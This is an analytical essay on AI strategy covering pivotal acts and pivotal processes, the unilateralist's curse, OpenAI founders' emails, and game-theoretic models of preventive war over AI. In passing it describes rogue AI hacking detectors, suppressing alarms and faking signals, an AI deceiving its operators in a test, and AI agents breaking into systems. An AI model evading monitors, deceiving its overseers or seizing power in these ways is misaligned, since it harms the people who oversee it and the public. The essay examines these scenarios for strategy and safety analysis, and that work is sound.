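Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act depends on the order in which AI abilities arrive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that AI will be able to suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, at least in a small way, well before it can double the pace of AI research. He expects that by the time it can do that, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, a four-month lead would allow as much safety work as 40 months at the old pace. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some experiments take a fixed time and people still have to decide whether to trust the results. Christiano also concedes that if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI would.

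Better defences have one advantage over safety research. A reckless developer can ignore a reliable method of alignment, but it can't stop others from repairing their software, guarding their laboratories or watching for stolen models. Each improvement lowers *q* in the calculation above. But defenders have to make these improvements everywhere, including in hospitals and water companies that are slow to replace old computers.

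Evidence of danger might also persuade governments to act. A developer could show officials an unaligned system deceiving its operators in a sealed test, which would be more convincing than a theoretical argument. But Christiano doesn't expect too much from governments. Stopping the development of powerful AI would require the kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of meeting a large new challenge, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. He still prefers influencing policy by ordinary means to using force.

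He also thinks AI will probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, and that it could take only months. Gradual measures would then have to work very quickly. A company can change its training methods in weeks, but a legislature might need a year to pass one law. The argument that no single actor needs to act for everyone is therefore stronger when it relies on technical measures than when it relies on political ones.

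### A pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, and accepts that no weak pivotal act exists. He takes the lack of a weak act as a reason not to let any single institution attempt the whole change. He would rather have many institutions each contribute a part, in what he calls a pivotal process. He thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would keep alarming everyone else with a plan to transform the world alone.

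Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices uses non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in different countries. Critch asks readers to assume that the system would be good enough, because his point is about who puts it in place. He doesn't predict that the necessary coordination will succeed.

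Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen burning GPUs as his own example to be open about how scary such plans are. In his view, spreading the work over many institutions doesn't bring it inside the Overton window.

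Other readers found practical problems. A detector able to recognise rogue AI would have to process complicated information and accept frequent updates, so a rogue system could probably hack it. It might then suppress the alarm, shield some computers from the pulses or fake the signal that a device had fired. Another reader pointed out that the pulse devices would probably contain explosives, and asked what would happen if the network was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. In that case, a false alarm would look very much like a missile attack.

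These are serious problems for Critch's example, which he offered only as a simplified sketch, but they don't show that many actors would need as much force as one. If every major state monitored and shut down dangerous computers on its own territory, most of the coercion would be domestic law enforcement. States would need to use force across borders only against those that refused to take part. A pivotal process could therefore reduce the foreign targets from every rival to a few holdouts, but a single holdout with nuclear weapons would bring the original problem back.

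### Sabotage in a slow takeoff

Herd describes what might happen if developers largely solve alignment and takeoff is fairly slow. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because people in charge of AI projects like power and partly because obedience is probably easier to build than good values. These early systems couldn't make machines that melt every GPU, so a leading project that wanted to stop its rivals would have to hack into and wreck their projects, then monitor the world closely for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate to nuclear war, or the people in charge might lose their nerve. Herd thinks a government would be more likely to try than a company, and that a government's attempt would carry a greater risk of nuclear war.

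The monitoring could be harder than the sabotage, because it has no end date. Bostrom calculates that constant surveillance of everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. Watching only large data centres would be far cheaper, but dangerous training would gradually move to smaller machines as it became more efficient. Bostrom also warns that stronger domestic surveillance could worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

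If nobody stops the spread of AGI, Herd expects more and more people to own systems that can improve themselves. He compares their situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each gains by betraying the others, whatever the others do. The first owner to order an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack probably wins. If vicious owners attack while better ones are still hoping for peace, the likely result is extinction or a permanent dystopia. Two days after publishing the essay, Herd added that this danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGI spread.

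One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins, it must have prevented anyone else from building a rival AI, so a pivotal act can't be as difficult as Herd claims. Herd answered that a pivotal act can be possible but bloody, and that decent people will put it off, which leaves the first move to the worst actor. Timing also removes some of the contradiction, because an early leader's AI may be too weak to stop everyone, and by the time any AI is strong enough, many people may own one.

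The owners may not face a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a player gains by attacking even when it is sure that nobody else will. A government content with its share of a peaceful world might attack only out of fear, in which case its rivals could reassure it. But Herd's argument requires only one owner who would attack anyway, and the more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them would.

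Herd is more hopeful if the AI has few owners. A handful of governments with similar values could perform a pivotal act together, or they could live with one another's AI, as nine nuclear states have lived with one another's weapons, though he doesn't think this would last indefinitely. He mainly hopes that the first people with superhuman AI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits widely so that other governments accept it, and enforce it with as little force as possible. The other governments would have to trust the enforcer with a large and growing advantage over them.

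### When one actor would have to act

The speed of AI takeoff affects whether one actor needs to act for everyone. A fast takeoff leaves little time for safety research, better defences or negotiation, and may give the leader enough power to stop everyone else. A slow takeoff gives these alternatives more time but leaves the leader with weaker and more dangerous tools. The leader needs to act for everyone only if it can stop the others before any of them can build rogue AI and the alternatives would take too long.

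The case for one actor acting for everyone also depends on defence failing. If careful developers hold most of the world's computing power and can contain the systems that careless ones lose control of, nobody needs to stop every builder. That case therefore requires some form of attack that works even against defenders with more computers and a head start, and that a careless or hostile builder can reach first.

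The claim that one actor must act for everyone is most plausible when a few actors can build dangerous AI and many more soon will. Two or three builders might be able to reach an agreement, while a thousand would be too many for one actor to find and stop unless it controlled something they all needed, such as advanced chips. Even with a few builders and many more on the way, a single actor would be necessary only if the leading few didn't trust one another enough to act together.

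If takeoff began today, closed developers' leads of weeks over one another, and of roughly four to ten months over open developers, would be short enough to meet the timing condition. The case that one actor must act for everyone depends at least as much on how well defenders with advanced AI would cope with a rogue system, and nobody has comparable measurements of that.

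## What the intention to act first does to a developer and its rivals

To carry out a pivotal act as soon as one became possible, a developer would have to hire people, build tools and choose targets well in advance. During that time, the plan would affect its staff and anyone outside who heard of it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that these effects do serious harm even if nobody carries out the plan.

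Critch criticises plans in which a team with aligned AGI forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. By "forcibly" he means by violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking a competitor to destroy its data, sending tiny robots to wreck its chips without hurting anyone, using machine-written media campaigns to get it closed by legal means, and demonstrating power before demanding that it shut down "or else". His objection doesn't apply to acts that leave rivals alone, such as running fifty researchers at high speed.

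### Inside the team

The trouble starts with hiring, because the team needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to distrust neighbouring institutions and be bad at working with them in good faith, so that other institutions stop wanting to help. An AI developer can't easily do without that help, since it usually depends on outsiders for chips, money and independent testing.

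As the team grows, its members no longer all know one another, and some leave for other employers. A feeling of "us against the world" becomes hard to sustain when members aren't sure who belongs to the group. A recruit with ordinary outside opinions starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. Critch predicts that the team will get along badly and be difficult to manage. If doubt looks like disloyalty, an engineer who suspects that the team's own AI isn't under control also has a reason to keep quiet, a danger Critch doesn't mention.

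If the team does get hold of a powerful technology, its members will want to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch thinks this pressure would make it hard to stop the team from doing something rash that raises the risk of extinction. The plan would also leave a leading team less time to act. A team three months ahead of its rivals may have only a few weeks if those rivals know what it intends.

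These are predictions about how people behave in organisations, and Critch offers no case of a developer that tried. His evidence that anyone holds the view comes from his own conversations. He had heard the argument from dozens of people, and at least a dozen stood by it when he pressed them. He added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share it. Many government weapons laboratories have functioned well enough for decades with staff who accept that their work threatens foreigners. But those staff have legal authority and some public support, which a private company planning sabotage would lack. Critch's points about hiring and trust are therefore stronger against companies than against states.

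### Outside the team

Critch expects other developers to react by racing. If the winner intends to shut everyone else down, coming second is worth nothing, so each developer has more reason to be first, both to keep some control over the future and to apply its own theory of how to make AI safe. He also expects the plan to cause fear, because departing staff will tell other companies about it, and employees there may worry about being hurt if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. Frightened people who think they are about to lose everything tend to take more risks, which can include cutting safety work.

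Some of Critch's readers thought outsiders would do more than race. If a company revealed it had AGI, its own government might seize it at once. If the company made threats, it would need protection from police with search warrants or, depending on its location, from a missile. This is premise 5 applied to companies, except that the government could strike a firm within its reach without starting a war. Giving up the intention to act first would remove only part of this danger, because outsiders could not check that the company had given it up.

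### Compared with what?

Critch denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should destroy the other projects' hardware, though he agrees with the people he is answering that one of those projects will probably build a deadly AGI if the world lets them all continue. He says that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He even wants humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

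John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Alarming demonstrations have not led the world to ban it, even though everyone understands what a plague is and nobody stands to make a fortune from the work. He argued that AI should be harder to ban, because its dangers are less widely understood and people do stand to make fortunes from it. He also complained that Critch lists the downsides of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing them with the alternative. He thought that aiming for one raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after accounting for how rivals would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without considering the years of fear that would precede it.

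Critch and his opponents differ over how likely governments are to deal with the danger together, and a small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a developer's plan has a 10 per cent chance of working, and that preparing it halves the chance that governments succeed if it fails. If governments would otherwise have had a 20 per cent chance, the plan lowers the overall chance of success from 20 per cent to 19. If they would have had only a 1 per cent chance, the plan raises it from 1 per cent to about 10. So even if Critch is right about all the harm that intentions do, someone who expects almost nothing from governments could still have good reason to favour the plan. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called the prospects for government action the biggest point of disagreement, and thought that Critch's opponents were more pessimistic than he was, not guilty of a fallacy.

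### If takeoff is fast

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, accepts that the strategy looks hostile and could provoke others to act first. But she thinks its critics compare unlike things, because they tend to assume a slow takeoff with many actors. She asks what a team should do if takeoff is fast, one actor will end up far ahead of everyone else, and no multinational project is available.

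Kosoy answers with a rough set of promises. The most important is that nobody should predictably regret having supported the project, or having failed to oppose it. The project would also obey international law, stay out of conflicts between states, and compensate economies that it disrupted. She allows two exceptions to obeying the law. The project could offer prisoners who face execution, or whose treatment violates international rules, the chance to leave for space colonies that it would build. It could also break any law, but only as far as necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or worse. Her example is sabotaging a laboratory that is about to build an unaligned AI, if neither the laboratory nor the authorities will act in time.

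Governments might find these promises reassuring, but the exception for catastrophes covers the case that rival developers fear. A rival would have to trust the project to judge whether its AI was safe, and the two may disagree about that. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the promises did not rule out punishing people who had failed to help. A bystander facing two such projects could not know which to support. Kosoy agreed that the project should not threaten such punishment.

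The same critic asked how anyone would know beforehand that they were in the kind of world Kosoy described. Kosoy replied that a team would only need to know that its own AI was aligned, and she conceded that the evidence for a fast takeoff was far from conclusive. But a team has to decide years ahead whether to become an organisation that could act alone. If it does, and takeoff turns out to be slow, it will have alarmed others needlessly.

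### Deciding only once the act is possible

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, tried to avoid this problem by separating the decision to found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, which he agreed is probably a bad idea, from the decision a team faces once it finds itself able to commit one. Such a team is in a very unusual position, he argued, and should conclude that AGI has more or less arrived, that takeoff is fast, and that regulation has failed, since it didn't stop the team. He suggested a norm that good people who stumble into this position should take the opportunity. He doubted that the norm would speed up the race, because bad people will seize power with or without it, and good people should be equally happy for any other good team to get there first.

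The inference to a fast takeoff is weaker than he suggests. As another commenter pointed out, an AI might spend a month finding a few flaws in common software and produce something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. That could disable many rival projects without a sudden jump in intelligence. The norm would also have to be public to spread, and then every developer would know that a well-meaning leader was likely to shut it down. That knowledge would bring back much of the fear Critch describes, unless developers really do think of one another as good.

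Alexander was more worried that a team might act before it was sure its own AI was aligned. He saw this as an ordinary cost-benefit decision, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in making it.

### The unilateralist's curse

There is one such reason, and it doesn't require any single team to be biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* actors, any of whom could take a step that affects everybody. All of them care only about the common good. Each estimates the value of the step with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

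1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors each have a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With three actors it would be 14 per cent, and with twenty, 64 per cent. Everyone in the group may be careful, but the most optimistic member decides what happens. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and has to pay for it.

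The error rate depends on how large the act's harm is relative to the typical error in the actors' estimates of it. In one of the paper's examples, the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each actor then has about a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the act, and with four actors the chance that at least one mistakenly goes ahead is about half. A 5 per cent error rate corresponds to a harm of about 1.6 standard deviations, so the ten actors in the first example are judging an act that is clearly bad.

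The same arithmetic makes a leader afraid of having many careless builders around it. If ten developers can build rogue AI, and several of them could also attack the rest, the leader should worry about mistaken attacks meant to prevent rogue AI as well as about careless building.

The formula holds only if the actors make their mistakes independently. AI developers would not, because they hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same papers. If all ten actors always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one acted would fall from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that all ten make the same mistake 2.5 per cent of the time, and that otherwise each errs independently, just often enough to keep its overall error rate at 5 per cent. The chance that at least one acts is then about 25 per cent.

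Correlated errors also make consultation less useful. If errors are independent, six or more of the ten would wrongly approve the act only about three times in a million, so a majority vote would prevent nearly all mistakes. With the shared mistake, a majority would approve it about 2.5 per cent of the time. Correlation therefore makes a lone mistaken attack less likely, but it also makes agreement from everyone else much less reassuring.

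Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should become more reluctant to act alone, in one version by waiting until the benefit looks large. If the true values of possible acts and the errors in judging them both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the only actor able to take a step should do so whenever it estimates the value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each actor if two could take the step, and to 1 if four could. Actors can follow this rule without communicating, which matters here because a developer that asked its rivals whether it should shut them down would reveal its plan.

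Another version asks an actor to imagine a vote among everyone able to take the step, and to go ahead only if it expects a majority in favour. A coercive pivotal act would nearly always fail this test, since most of the voters would be its targets. According to the paper, such a vote can also be skewed, because people who judged a project too dangerous may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. For example, anyone who declined to found an AI company because AGI seemed too dangerous would have no vote.

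The model fits pivotal acts imperfectly because it assumes that the value of a step doesn't depend on who takes it. Developers and governments care a great deal about who ends up with the power to shut down everyone else's AI. Even if they had identical information and identical estimates of the risk of rogue AI, each could still prefer to be the one that acts.

The curse is also no argument for waiting if the act really is beneficial, because having many possible actors then makes it more likely that at least one will see this. The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a step that needs everybody. If five governments must all approve a good agreement and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the agreement fails about 23 per cent of the time. People who despair of joint action can therefore find some support in the same paper.

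History doesn't clearly favour conformity either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents acting alone have often brought about what people now regard as progress. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the pressure to conform used to be so strong that the curse may have usefully offset it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession.

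Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains why individual misjudgements often do little harm. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no such checks exist, and Armstrong names future AI as a case that combines a new technology, weak regulation and a small chance of an extreme disaster. A pivotal act is also meant to be impossible for anyone to reverse, so a team considering one should demand much stronger evidence than its own best estimate.

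### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

One of the paper's historical cases shows how fear of a rival can overcome this kind of reluctance. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and this set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

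Something similar appears in the early emails of OpenAI's founders, which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its head, Sam Altman, and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, the AI company led by Demis Hassabis. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a prediction in the case's documents of "a very low probability of a good future" unless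 somebody slowed Hassabis down.

The founders responded by trying to get ahead. In July 2017, co-founder Ilya Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI. The list included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which he hoped to get through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. About a week later, Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's ambitions in AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work.

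By September the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and had begun to fear one another. On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. He said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He argued that because he and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also questioned why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk had written a week earlier that he would have control at first, but that this would change quickly as the board grew and his influence over it fell to about a quarter.

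Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. According to a summary by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, five years later.

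The emails are good evidence that fear of what a rival might do with AGI helped to create another competitor. They don't show that DeepMind planned to dominate anyone, and the fear didn't seem to depend on such a plan. They also support part of what Critch says about distrust. The founders shared the aim of preventing a dictatorship, yet within two years of founding OpenAI some of them suspected that one of the others could establish one.

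These exchanges don't show how developers would respond to a real plan for a pivotal act. The founders talked about recruiting, chips and money, and nobody proposed sabotaging DeepMind. The founders feared a person in command of an obedient AI, which is a different danger from rogue AI. But a leader who stopped rogue AI by force might well inspire the same fear.

The emails also don't show how much of the racing came from fear. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had influenced their decisions. They and Musk were bargaining over control, so each side had a reason to describe its position in terms of the fate of the world. The two sides also give different accounts of why the negotiations ended. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, written during the lawsuit, says they ended when the others refused to give Musk full control. Musk wrote in an email at the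 time that he would not be a fool who provided free funding for somebody else's start-up.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and growing the staff from 100 at the end of that year to 900 two years later.

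## Why a state might attack before the balance shifts

OpenAI's founders feared what DeepMind would do with AGI, and the most they could do was try to build it first. A government with the same fear could also wreck its rival's data centres. Political scientists have worked out when such an attack would be rational, and their main explanation doesn't require either side to be aggressive or mistaken.

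### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

War is destructive, so two states can nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whether or not it won. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked what could stop rational governments from agreeing on such a division, and gave two main answers.

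Secrecy is one reason a state might attack. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they often gain by exaggerating, so a state learns little by asking a rival whether it would fight. Proving an advantage can also weaken it. Fearon notes that in 1904 Japan's leaders couldn't explain to Russia how they planned to win a war without making the plan less likely to work. A government able to shut down a rival's power grid through an unknown software flaw would have the same problem, because the rival would repair the flaw after seeing the proof.

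The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between states that have no secrets from each other. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength later, and its rival would like to accept. But no court or police force can hold states to their word. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

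In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. A government could be certain that a rival with superintelligence would never invade, and still expect to lose every later dispute over trade, borders or military bases. So reassurance about the rival's intentions would not be enough to remove the motive for a preventive attack.

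### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the shift in power has to be. Two states dispute a prize, such as control of a region, that yields 1 per period for ever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, which means that they value a benefit next period at nine-tenths of the same benefit now. The whole prize is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the declining state went to war now, it would win with probability 0.6, and the winner would keep the prize for good. The war would cost the declining state 0.2 per period, so war now is worth

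(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 4.

If it waits, the most its rival can do for it at once is to hand over the whole prize for the first period. After that the rival is stronger, and Fearon assumes that it can make take-it-or-leave-it demands. It will leave the declining state only as much as that state could get by fighting, which depends on *p*′, its later chance of winning. Waiting is therefore worth at most

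1 + 0.9 × max(0, *p*′ − 0.2) / 0.1.

If *p*′ = 0.55, waiting is worth 4.15 and peace holds. If *p*′ = 0.1, waiting is worth only 1 and the state attacks.

The attack is wasteful. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each side, while war is worth 4 to the declining state and, if the rival loses as much from fighting, 2 to the rival. The rival would gladly promise the even split. But both sides can foresee that once the declining state has only one chance in ten of winning, it would lose more from a war than it could expect to gain, so the rival could take everything without a fight.

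A high enough cost of war still prevents an attack. If war costs 0.55 per period, attacking now is worth (0.6 − 0.55) / 0.1 = 0.5. That is less than the value of one good period followed by nothing, so the state waits even when *p*′ = 0.1. A war between nuclear powers could be far more destructive than the one in this example.

Fearon writes the same test as a formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *C* the declining state's total cost of war, and δ the discount factor. The declining state attacks if

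δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − δ)².

In the example, a cost of 0.2 per period adds up to *C* = 2, so the right-hand side is 0.02. If the rival's chance rises only from 0.40 to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.005. If it rises to 0.90, the left-hand side is 0.41.

These numbers make war look somewhat too likely. Under Fearon's assumption of take-it-or-leave-it demands, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall from 60 per cent to anything below about 53. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general test, which allows the rising state to be as generous as it can credibly promise to be, though it will never accept less than it could get by fighting. If war also costs the rival 0.2 per period, the rival could later get (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 7 of the total of 10 by fighting when *p*′ = 0.1. That leaves at most 3 for the declining state, worth 2.7 today, so waiting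 is worth up to 3.7. This is still less than the 4 it can expect from attacking now, so war follows. But if *p*′ = 0.3, waiting is worth up to 5.5 under Powell's test and only 1.9 under Fearon's assumption. Moderate shifts in power therefore lead to war only if the stronger side keeps a large share of what peace saves.

Under Powell's general condition, war breaks out when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, the part of the total benefits that neither side could secure by fighting. Here the two sides could secure 4 and 2 of the 10 at the outset, which leaves a surplus of 4. In today's value, what the rival could expect to secure by fighting rises from 2 to 6.3, a shift of 4.3, which is larger than the surplus.

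### Why the speed of AI progress matters

A decline may not lead to war if it is slow enough. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 60 to 10 per cent in ten equal steps, no single step would come close to using up the surplus, and the rival could offer enough to avoid war each time. The same total change in a single period leads to war. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would be a very large and sudden shift, while a ten-year takeoff would leave time for repeated bargaining. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state has built it. The essay calls this war pre-emptive, although it would usually be preventive in the sense used here.

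Bargaining is also harder when states are bargaining over a source of power. Suppose two governments are negotiating over how many advanced chips one of them may buy. Each concession makes the buyer stronger and so better able to demand the next. An earlier model by Fearon showed that this need not lead to war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. Powell adds that war becomes certain if one concession causes a big enough jump. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, the buyer's chance of winning a war has to jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth. Powell thinks that control of a river or mountain pass seldom makes that much difference. Computing power might, if having more than a certain amount let a country automate its AI research and outpace everyone else.

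A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon compares this with the "compensation" that European powers allowed one another when one gained territory. A state that leads in AI could share its chips or its best model with the state that fears it, so that their relative power never changes much. However, sharing makes rogue AI harder to prevent, because every state that receives the technology could also build AI and might lose control of it.

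### Adding rogue AI

In the peaceful version of the example, where *p*′ = 0.55, the balance of power hardly moves. Now suppose there is also a one-off 10 per cent chance, after the first period, that the rival's AI destroys everything, and value that outcome at zero. The later periods were worth 3.15 to the declining state, and it now has only a 90 per cent chance of enjoying them. Waiting falls to

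1 + 0.9 × 3.15 = 3.835.

War is still worth 4 to the state if it removes the danger, so the state attacks, even though it does not fear that its rival will dominate it. It would also attack at any other level of danger above about 4.8 per cent.

The result changes if the attack only partly succeeds. If it halves the danger to 5 per cent, war is worth 0.4 in the first period plus 0.95 × 3.6 afterwards, or 3.82, and waiting is again slightly better. The attack is worthwhile only if it removes more than about 54 per cent of the danger. A raid on one country's data centres might fall short of that, and it could increase the danger if the victim moves its work to a secret site and skips safety tests to make up for lost time.

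A small danger is enough to cause war in this example because the example lies close to the boundary between peace and war. With Powell's more generous bargaining, waiting would be worth up to 7.75 before accounting for the danger, and the danger would have to exceed about 56 per cent to make an attack worthwhile. The rival would also have a strong interest in making its own AI safer, since it would die too. If inspectors could confirm that new precautions had cut the danger from 10 to 4 per cent, peace would hold even on Fearon's harsher assumption. But this assumes that both governments agree about the danger. A rival that puts it at one in a thousand will see the demand for inspectors as an excuse for spying.

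Powell also describes a route to war that involves no shift in power. Defending the status quo costs money every year, so a state may prefer to make one expensive attempt to eliminate a threat rather than keep paying for protection indefinitely. This reasoning could apply to monitoring for rogue AI, although an attack would save the cost of monitoring only if nobody could start a dangerous project afterwards.

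### The fear of being struck first

A declining state may attack because it expects to be weaker later, but states can also fight because going first is itself an advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate.

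The advantage of striking first has to be large compared with the cost of war. Let *p*f be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p*s its chance if it strikes second, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs. No peaceful division is safe if

*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B.

Suppose again that two states dispute territory worth 100 and that war would cost each side 10. If the first state would win 70 per cent of the time by attacking first and 40 per cent of the time if its rival attacked first, it will want at least 60 to keep the peace. Its rival, which wins 60 per cent of the time if it attacks first, will want at least 50. Those demands add up to 110, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. If war cost each side 20, they would accept 50 and 40, and a peaceful division would be possible.

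The inequality applies only if striking first raises the chance of victory. A weapon that gives no first-strike advantage but makes both total victory and total defeat more likely can make war less attractive to states that care most about survival. AI weapons might have either effect. A cyberattack that permanently disabled a rival's defences would favour whoever struck first, but the advantage would be much smaller if the rival could restore its systems within a week.

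Powell shows that preemptive war has the same cause as preventive war. A state that does not strike today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, which transfers power to the rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise treat holding back as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. The two motives could therefore reinforce each other. A government expecting to fall behind in AI would have a reason to attack soon, and its rival, knowing this, would have a reason to attack first.

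Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to make other quarrels more dangerous, by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, than to cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but even they did not argue that one side would always attack whatever the diplomats agreed. Their countries had been living at peace with the same weapons.

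The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could lead two states into war even if each would attack only if it expected the other to. Suppose that each state values peace at 10, striking first at 6 and being struck at 0. A state should then wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. Even if it sees no hostile intent in its rival, it should strike first if it believes the rival puts the chance of being attacked above 40 per cent, because it should then expect the rival to strike. The rival may be reasoning the same way.

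According to Fearon, two states in this position should be able to solve the problem by talking, since both want peace and both know it. He also cites an earlier article in which Powell denied that rational adversaries would fall into such a spiral. Their scepticism is persuasive if each side is certain of the other's preferences and can't mistake an accident for an attack. Otherwise, rogue AI could start the fear. No person ordered the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese military laboratory in the same way, officials in Beijing would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether the United States had begun a war. A leader known to be preparing a pivotal act would give its rivals an even better reason to expect an attack.

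### A race in which catastrophe cancels out

Formal models of the AI race mostly deal with the choice between speed and caution, which is less drastic than the choice between war and peace. They are relevant to preventive attacks because researchers can use them to test whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, Tan (2026) argues that it would not.

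In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy, and is aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, both states suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the benefits if all goes well, and Tan expects *S* to be close to zero. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

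and the follower's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in the payoffs for leading and following, so it cancels out when a state compares them.

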